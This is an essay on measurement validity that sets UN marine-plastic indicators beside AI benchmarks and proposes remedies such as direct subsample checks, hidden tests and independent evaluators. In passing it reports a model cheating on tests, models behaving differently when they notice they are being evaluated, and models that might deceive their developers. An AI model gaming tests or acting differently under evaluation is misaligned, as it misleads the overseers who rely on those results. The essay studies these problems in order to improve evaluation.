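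For plastic, the equivalent is still hypothetical, since no government is known to have improved its modelled figure by revising its waste statistics. For safety, the evidence comes from small experiments. In one, adding a single line sharply reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating without changing the model.

### Where the cases differ

The largest difference is that people have far less incentive to game plastic figures than AI scores. This makes the plastic case a poor illustration of Goodhart's law, and it makes the problem worse for AI. But the plastic figures were poor measures of progress even though hardly anyone had a reason to game them, so removing the commercial pressure on AI benchmarks would not be enough to make them valid.

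Unlike plastic, a model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. People may clean a beach because surveyors are coming, but the bottles drift the same way whether or not anyone counts them. A model's reaction to testing matters most for safety, and nothing in the marine evidence helps with it.

AI evaluations change much faster than the UN's indicators. The UN has held two full reviews of its indicators since 2015, while SWE-bench Pro went from hard to nearly useless in under a year. AI evaluators can replace a bad test more quickly than the UN can replace a bad indicator, but they can also lose a test before they have learned what its scores predict. Judgements about the evidence also go out of date. Uuk and colleagues published in October 2026 but covered systems only up to mid-2025. They judged situational awareness weakly implausible, yet by December AISI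 had reported a model that nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Situational awareness covers more than noticing tests, so the two findings don't strictly conflict, but a reader who relied on the earlier judgement would be badly misinformed.

In both fields, the party being measured can influence the result. National statistical offices can replace UNEP's modelled figures with their own data, but UNEP publishes those data only if it considers them accurate or the country has confirmed them during validation. No equivalent body validates most published AI scores. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, describes the standard practice as one where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

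AI capabilities are easier to check directly than marine plastic. An evaluator can run the same model a thousand times on new questions with known answers, which costs far less than trawling the seabed. Remedies that depend on direct checks should therefore work better for AI capabilities than for marine plastic or AI safety.

### Defining the target first

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to a test. The paper uses a framework from political science with four levels: a background concept with all its possible meanings, a systematised concept with an explicit definition, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements.

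The main example is text that demeans social groups. A team would first decide which groups to cover and what "demeans" means, then list observable patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, and finally write instructions for the people who count those patterns. If someone objects that the list leaves out slurs, the team can see that the definition needs to change and that better counting won't help.

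The UN already separated the concept from the measurement, with diplomats responsible for the target and statisticians for the indicator. This wasn't enough for target 14.1, because nobody between the two groups had the authority to decide whether "pollution" meant the plastic already in the sea or the plastic entering it. The framework would have exposed that gap, but governments would still have had to fill it.

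Writing a definition takes little work compared with running a benchmark, but getting people to agree on it may take a lot. Wallach and colleagues concede that persuading AI researchers to adopt their framework will be a lot of work. They give examples of muddled benchmarks as evidence, but don't show that benchmarks built their way predict real results better. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) is harsher and calls many benchmarks "largely useless" because they lack evidence of construct validity. That seems too strong, since a test can still help rank similar models even when it's unclear what the test measures.

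### Checking a subsample directly

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR checked SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests against the standard of a real project, where a maintainer decides whether to merge a fix into the code. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models and 47 human fixes that the projects had merged, without being told who or what had written each one.

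The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human fixes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. The models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates.

Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 per cent of problems and the maintainers accept its fixes on 25 per cent. Dividing 25 by the human baseline of 0.68 gives 37, so the adjusted gap is 23 points. But with only 47 human fixes, the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the gap between 14 and 29 points.

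METR leaves open whether the models could do better, since they had one attempt each, while a human programmer usually gets feedback and tries again. The check will also go out of date. The newest model in it was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and there was weak evidence that the gap was widening by about 10 points a year, so applying the same correction to the models of late 2026 would be a guess.

Still, this remedy has the best evidence from AI itself, and it needed only four paid reviewers. UNEP could do something similar by trawling off a few dozen of the beaches that volunteers survey, although ships would cost more. For AI safety, the closest equivalent is OpenAI's comparison of similar decisions in tests and in real use. A small sample won't help with very rare failures, because it will probably contain none.

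### Uncertainty and labels

Publishing a margin of error takes little effort. It guards against mistaking noise for a real difference, but not against measuring the wrong thing. NIST, the US government's standards institute, has demonstrated a family of statistical models for estimating this margin, using the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The statistical models separate variation due to the questions from variation due to the language models, and in many cases they measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

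Outsiders can run such an analysis only if they have the result for each question, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes requiring the release of such data. However, publishing the questions lets developers train on them. An evaluator could publish a result for each numbered question and keep the text private, but outsiders then couldn't check whether the questions were any good. Evaluators at a meeting that AISI describes did not settle how much they should disclose.

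For marine plastic, clearer labels would be a good start and would take almost no effort to add. The names of the UN's satellite series on algae include "remote sensing", but the name of the series on beach litter from national land-based sources doesn't include "modelled". Someone who downloads the beach litter figures, which are in tonnes, could easily take them for a count.

A label such as "validated by the country" needs more care, because the UN's guidelines treat a country's silence as agreement. The IAEG-SDGs reports that countries' responses to validation requests vary, partly because some mailing lists are out of date. An estimate could therefore count as accepted because the email went to someone who had left the statistical office. The label should distinguish a country that checked the number from one that never answered.

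The IAEG-SDGs also calls for minimum quality criteria that all countries accept and for clearer guidance on when to use proxies. AI evaluators already have similar guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which advises them to document whether a benchmark measures the quality of interest directly, is only conceptually related to it, or predicts a later outcome. UNEP could publish the same statement for each plastic series, with the date when someone last checked the link. The AI guidance leaves out tests of how models tend to behave, which include many of the safety tests.

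### A public grade for readiness

The UN's tiers showed publicly which indicators lacked a method, and agencies then developed most of the missing methods. Because standards for AI evaluation are so new, a similar public grade for AI tests would help a buyer or regulator distinguish a mature test from an experimental one. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

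The tiers also show how such a grade can mislead, because they don't rate how well an indicator fits its target. International agencies told the IAEG-SDGs that the group had applied its criteria inconsistently, which led to disputes. An indicator with a good tier may still lack enough data to show a trend. For several goals, including those on gender equality and climate, coverage is still below 30 per cent under a measure that requires at least two data points since 2015.

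An AI grade should therefore cover validity as well as readiness, and it should apply to a particular use of a test. GSM8K could get a high grade for grade-school arithmetic and a low one for reasoning in general. The ratings by Uuk and colleagues are a decent prototype, but they depend heavily on the graders. The verdict on situational awareness would be "highly implausible" with stricter scoring and could be "weakly plausible" with more generous scoring. Publishing the separate ratings along with the overall verdict would let readers see how easily the verdict could change.

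A practical reason to start soon is that the EU's code requires companies' model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, and none of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues assessed had much of it. Those were research papers rather than companies' compliance tests, but companies probably won't find it easy either.

### Proxies that fail in different ways

Using several proxies helps only if their errors are different. Suppose each proxy has an error with a variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The error variance of the average of k proxies is:

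r + (1 − r)/k

Averaging ten similar benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduces the error variance only to 0.82 times that of a single benchmark, while averaging two proxies with uncorrelated errors reduces it to 0.5 times. Adding an eleventh set of short exam questions would therefore reduce the error much less than adding one measure of a different kind.

A randomised trial that compares people working with and without an AI tool is a different kind of measure. In early 2025 METR found that open-source developers were slower when they used AI, although the best models could then complete 40 to 52 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. This conflicting result was more informative than a similar result from another benchmark would have been. But trials are slow and expensive, and the models may be obsolete by the time the results are published.

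A trial can also measure the wrong thing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcomes that are easy to score, such as speed, and tasks where an AI tool raises scores through fluent or wordy text. For example, if graders prefer long essays, a writing assistant may score well in a trial only because it produces longer ones.

Comparing proxies that should be unrelated is also useful. Wallach and colleagues cite research in which models' mathematics scores correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data. A good measure of mathematical reasoning shouldn't depend on that frequency. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes applying psychologists' formal measurement models to benchmark results, which would make such checks more systematic.

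For marine plastic, beach counts, trawls and weights of plastic caught in rivers would be a good mix, because tourists affect beach counts much more than the other two. Collecting all three would cost a lot more than counting on beaches alone. A country that can't afford to do this everywhere could collect them together at a few sites.

### Tests that nobody has seen

A hidden test prevents a developer from preparing for particular questions. NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data, according to Defense One (2026). It begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it won't replace the popular coding and reasoning benchmarks soon.

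OpenAI recommends other precautions for published tests, such as password protection and marker strings that help developers filter the test out of their training data. These protect against accidental training on the test, but not against a developer who wants the answers. Private tests written and graded by experts are safer, though OpenAI acknowledges that they take a lot of resources. They also become less useful with repeated use, because a company learns a little about how to score well each time it receives a score, even if it never sees a question.

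The marine equivalent would be to survey a new random sample of beaches each year without announcing which ones. A government could then prepare for the survey only by cleaning the whole coast, which would be a good outcome. But new random samples measure change less precisely than repeat visits to the same beaches, so a sensible design would combine a fixed list with a hidden sample. If the listed beaches improved much faster than the others, people would probably be cleaning them because of the survey. Comparing a model's scores on public and private questions of equal difficulty can serve the same purpose.

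Keeping the questions secret helps less with safety tests, because a model that has never seen a scenario may still recognise it as staged.

### Evaluators who don't depend on the developer

The strongest evidence for any of these remedies comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on companies that check whether plants obey pollution limits. Under the usual system, the plants hired and paid their own auditors. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59 per cent did.

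When the experiment changed their incentives, the auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their emissions. This is much better evidence for independence than the usual argument that it seems sensible, because it shows an effect on the pollution as well as on the reports.

AI has the same conflict of interest, and the remedy is only partly in place. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the companies. Even when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

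Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. That would weaken the link between an evaluator's findings and its next contract. But the plan would have the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If the companies also controlled who got the work, the conflict of interest would return, so someone other than the companies should assign the evaluators.

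Using an independent evaluator does not fix a bad measure. An honest auditor with the right instrument can measure the pollution coming out of a chimney, but there is no such instrument for whether a model would deceive its developers. Even if an independent evaluator honestly reports the result of a weak alignment test, that result is still weak evidence. Outsiders may also lack access that insiders have. Companies can find serious faults in tests on which their own models did well, as OpenAI did in its audits of coding benchmarks.

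### Retiring a measure

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it, and withdrew its support for the successor five months after recommending it. In both cases the audit came after the scores had shaped how people saw the models. A rule set in advance for when to retire a benchmark would prompt earlier audits.

A fixed retirement date is simple but arbitrary, since one test may stay useful for five years and another for five months. It seems better to retire a test when it meets a set condition, such as the leading models coming within its margin of error of the highest achievable score, or a yearly audit finding that more than a tenth of its tasks are broken. These thresholds are judgement calls, and nobody has tested whether such rules work.

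Audits are starting to need less human work. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks, then had AI agents inspect them by running the tests and reading the code. The agents were more lenient than the human engineers, so they are better for finding suspicious tasks than for confirming that a task is sound. OpenAI would have avoided some embarrassment if it had audited the benchmark this way before recommending it.

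Retiring a measure is more disruptive at the UN, where it breaks a data series that countries have paid for. Agencies complained that the two full reviews of the indicators took a lot of work and changed little. In either field, running the old and new measures side by side for a while keeps some of the history. AI evaluators can do this in days by testing old models on the new benchmark, but UNEP would need a few years of overlap before it dropped a plastic series.

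### Writing "not measured"

A weak number can do more harm than a gap because people will use it. The IAEG-SDGs' view that incomplete coverage "should not be interpreted as failure" applies well to marine plastic. A country with no beach surveys would lose very little if the UN left its entry blank in progress tables instead of reporting a modelled tonnage, and kept the model for tracing where litter drifts.

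The group's warning that countries could use gaps to hide poor performance applies at least as much to AI companies, which could publish good safety scores and leave out bad ones. The remedy only works if someone other than the reporting party writes the list, and every item on it gets either a result or "not measured" with a reason. Companies could reasonably choose from the causes of data gaps that the IAEG-SDGs names, which include missing sources, legal limits, low priority and sensitive subjects, and they would at least have to defend a choice such as "low priority" for a deception test.

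Leaving an entry blank is not good enough. UNEP did so for 2025 and 2026, and readers can't tell whether the plastic data were missing, late or simply not entered.

No one has trialled such a rule. Its main drawback is political, because a page full of "not measured" looks bad next to a rival's page of high scores. For some AI risks the entry might also be permanent, since a realistic test would be too dangerous to run. Uuk and colleagues argue that regulators should not demand the same standard of evidence for every kind of risk, because some are inherently harder to study. That is fair, but varying the standard also gives regulators more room to act on weak evidence, so they should have to explain why a better test isn't possible.
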